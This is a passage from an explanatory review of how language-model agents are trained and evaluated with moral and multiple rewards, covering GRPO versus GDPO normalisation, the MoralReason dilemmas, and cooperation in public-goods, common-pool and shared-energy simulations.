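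*Pedagogical Games* tests transfer to tasks that differ more from the training games. Fine-tuning models with moral rewards on numerical games that contained no moral language reduced harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments by up to 35 per cent. This happened only with repeated public goods games whose complexity suited the model's ability. Training on pairwise reciprocity games, which include the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, did not transfer. A model that behaves well in a few two-player games therefore may not behave well elsewhere.

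A designer can also build a moral objective into training examples. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) calculated the best moves in classic economic games for two kinds of player, one purely self-interested and one that also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imitate the reasoning and moves of one or the other. The moral player's utility combines self-interest and morality into one objective before any training examples are created.

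The two versions also behaved differently outside the games. In a simulated market with two sellers, the moral version set lower prices than the self-interested one, and it priced well below the competitive benchmark when prompts stressed competition. This is odd because two sellers who charge the same price earn the most at the monopoly price, so a seller who asked what would happen if both did the same should charge more. The fine-tuning changed how the model set prices, but probably not by teaching it the formula behind the examples.

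### Moral dilemmas in words

An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, trained a model on written dilemmas. They used 680 scenarios, each with two possible actions, on which human annotators had disagreed. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled each scenario with the action it chose under utilitarian, deontological and virtue ethics, so the labels show how one model applies each theory. In a scenario about a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again, Claude chose to kill the enemy under utilitarian ethics and refused under the other two.

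Of the 171 scenarios on which the theories disagreed, the researchers used 119 for training and 50 for testing. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, for each theory. Each copy received a reward of 3 for the theory's choice, −1 for the other choice and −3 for an unclear answer. It also received 0.3 for each of the theory's keywords that appeared in its reasoning, up to a total of 2.

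The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several answers to the same prompt, here four, and compares them with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

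An and Du measure success by scoring how closely a model follows each of the three theories relative to the others, and the three scores add up to 1. A model that followed all three equally would score 0.33 on each, so a score of 0.96 doesn't mean that 96 per cent of its answers were correct.

| Training | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before moral training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
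| Utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Deontological | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
| Virtue | No gain | No gain | 0.586, then falling |

The deontological copy reached its peak of 0.657 halfway through training and then declined. An and Du report each copy's best test result during training, which inflates all the scores. Training on virtue ethics only lowered the virtue score. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned towards virtue ethics, but its starting score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement, so the failure is still unexplained.

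An and Du capped the keyword bonus so that a wrong choice with every keyword (−1 + 2 = 1) earns less than a right choice with none (3). The cap limits total rewards, but GRPO then rescales them within each group of answers. If four answers all make the right choice and contain 0, 1, 2 and 3 keywords, their rewards run only from 3.0 to 3.9, but their advantages run from −1.34 to 1.34. If two answers are right, two are wrong and none has keywords, the advantages are 1 and −1. So when all the answers make the same choice, the model learns only from their vocabulary, and just as strongly as it would from the difference between right and wrong choices.

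### Adding rewards before or after normalisation

Language-model developers routinely train on several rewards, such as correctness, style and length. According to the survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), multi-objective methods combine rewards in a calibrated weighted sum, and all have difficulty keeping any one reward from dominating. The standard approach with GRPO, according to *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), is to add the weighted rewards and then normalise the total, as An and Du did.

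Adding rewards before normalizing them loses information. Suppose three of four answers score 0 on two rewards. The fourth answer's advantage is 1.73 whether it scores 1 on one reward or on both, because doubling its total also doubles the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, calls this reward collapse. A reward that varies widely can also dominate the others, as *Decomposer* (2026) points out.

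*GDPO* (2026) reverses the order:

1. The model generates a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer gets a separate score on every reward.
2. The algorithm normalises each reward within the group, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. It adds the normalised rewards, with a weight on each if the designer wants one.
4. It rescales the sums across all the prompts in the batch, so that adding more rewards does not inflate the training signal.
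5. It updates the model towards answers with positive sums and away from the others.

In the example above, the answer that succeeds on both rewards now gets 3.46 before the final rescaling, twice as much as the answer that succeeds on one. In a test on mathematical reasoning, training collapsed with GRPO but not with the new order.

*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that adding the rewards first gives the same signal to answers in the same group with equal weighted totals, whatever their mix of rewards. This is a defect only if the weights are a rough guess, because a designer who is indifferent between two mixes would want them treated alike.

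Normalising first has a serious drawback for a moral reward. Suppose that, with the combined reward of Tennant and colleagues, the opponent cooperated in the last round and does so again. The model cooperates in two of its four answers and defects in the other two.

| Answer | Payoff | Moral penalty | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
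| Defect | 4 | −3 | −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The model learns to cooperate if the rewards are added before they are normalised. If each reward is normalised first, the model learns nothing, because a penalty of 3, or even 300, then counts exactly as much as a gain of 1. Normalising removes the scale of each reward, as variance voting does, so only a moral weight above 1 in step 3 would restore the norm. A weight from ethical embedding depends on the size of the rewards, so its guarantee would not hold if they were normalised first.

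GDPO keeps the rewards separate for one step longer than GRPO, but both methods combine them before each update and produce one policy with a fixed trade-off. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) comes closer to MORL because its language model takes the reward weights as an input, so a user can choose them at deployment. Like other weight-conditioned networks, the model still misses trade-offs off the convex hull.

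None of these papers on multi-reward training tests a shared-resource dilemma. Their methods are for tasks such as mathematics, image captioning and turning music into code, where one model's answer does not change the resources left for another.

### Hundreds of agents and a common pool

Existing models have a mixed record in shared-resource games. Most groups of language-model agents in the fishing simulation of *Cooperate or Collapse* failed to preserve the stock. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups. They asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies in words and then turn them into programs. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. The prompt therefore sets the objective, and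 the programs play without further training.

In the common-pool game, each player takes either a small share of the stock or one twice as large. Half the stock remains and grows back completely if everyone takes the small share, but nothing remains if everyone takes the large one. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well in groups of every size. Gemini's did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 they achieved only half the possible welfare, even with no selfish strategies present.

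The researchers then simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. The table shows where these populations settled. Welfare runs from 0 per cent for the lowest possible total payoff to 100 per cent for the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
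| Collective risk (enough players must pay to avert a disaster) | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective users, who then do well enough for others to copy them. Another reason, suggested by the rules of the common-pool game, is that a defector in a large group barely reduces its own next harvest. With four players and a full stock of 16, a lone defector takes 4 instead of 2, and the stock recovers only to 13.5. With 64 players and a stock of 256, the stock recovers to 254 after one player defects.

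The players were anonymous and could not communicate. The researchers used small models at low reasoning effort to save money. The results also depend on how strongly users favour success when choosing what to copy, but larger groups carried the greater risk throughout.

### An energy reserve that runs out

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) asked when agents begin to deplete a shared energy reserve. Four copies of the same model each manage a household that produces solar-style surpluses by day and needs electricity at night. After using their own supplies, the four households together need 11 kWh a night from the reserve. The reserve replenishes fastest when half full, and the researchers varied that peak rate. They prompted each agent to keep its own service running and warned it that heavy use could reduce later capacity for everyone.

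The table gives the average shortfall below the half-full level, as a fraction of that level, over 24 rounds.

| Peak replenishment per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

At the lowest rate, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. A small change would have prevented this, because the nightly gap between need and replenishment was 1.83 kWh, less than 0.5 kWh per household, or about 5 per cent of a household's night-time demand.

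Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested households would preserve the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95 per round, so self-interest alone does not explain the result. At 0.90, such households would drain it about as badly as the models did. The models therefore behaved as if they were short-sighted, though poor planning, a limited understanding of how the reserve renews itself, or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not help GPT or Grok.

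Nobody trained these models on a moral reward or asked them to protect the group, so the experiment measures foresight more than moral disposition. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) added an explicit moral context to a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, but models often failed to act on it, particularly when the moral choice lowered their payoff.

### Inferring the weights from behaviour

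Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, work backwards from a model's choices to the trade-off that would best explain them. Apart from a constant factor, they assume that an agent values an outcome at

$$U = \theta_m \bigl[(1-\theta_a) X + \theta_a Y\bigr] - \theta_{eq} \lvert X - Y \rvert + \theta_{env} E$$

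where X is its own payoff, Y its partner's and E the effect on the environment. The weights on money, inequality and the environment add up to 1 (ignoring the sign of the inequality weight), and $\theta_a$ is the partner's share of the weight on money. A low contribution might reflect selfishness or poor planning, so the method also estimates how far ahead the agent plans and how consistently it chooses.

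The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a common-pool game. They also gave the models 15 preference tests, ten established and five they designed themselves, mostly simple choices about dividing money or paying for environmental benefits. In those tests, all three models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own and gave the environment a high weight. They were much less generous in the games than the tests suggested, giving their partner's payoff almost no weight. In the common-pool game, they gave the environment almost no weight either. Inequality mattered little in both the tests and the games.

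A low weight on the environment does not always lead to a bad environmental outcome. In the common-pool game, crowding reduces everyone's returns, so an agent that puts weight only on money may still limit its use of the shared resource.

Abels and colleagues also wrote prompts for 24 profiles with different priorities. The models followed the broad priorities well but not the exact balance. In the games, profiles meant to give money a weight of one third or one half produced nearly identical estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. A profile meant to give weight only to the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game. Prompts are the easiest way to change a trade-off at deployment, but in these tests they were imprecise, and they were least reliable in the common-pool game, where the agents shared a depletable stock. The games lasted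 at most five rounds, against a scripted partner whose rule the model was given.

### Trained agents among untrained ones

Designers usually cannot train the other agents that theirs will interact with. In *Alignment Propagation*, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues fine-tune a single "seed" agent to cooperate and study how cooperation spreads from it to untrained agents. Their two settings are a social dilemma with group discussion, and Sugarscape, a simulated world in which agents compete for resources and negotiate in pairs.

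Sugarscape tests a trained disposition in a setting closer to a commons than the matrix games are, and its agents can talk, unlike those in the common-pool and energy experiments. But training an agent to cooperate differs from training it on separate task and moral rewards. To compare reward designs directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on a merged reward and another on separate rewards with adjustable weights, then place each among untrained agents in a simulation where they share a lake that can run out of fish.
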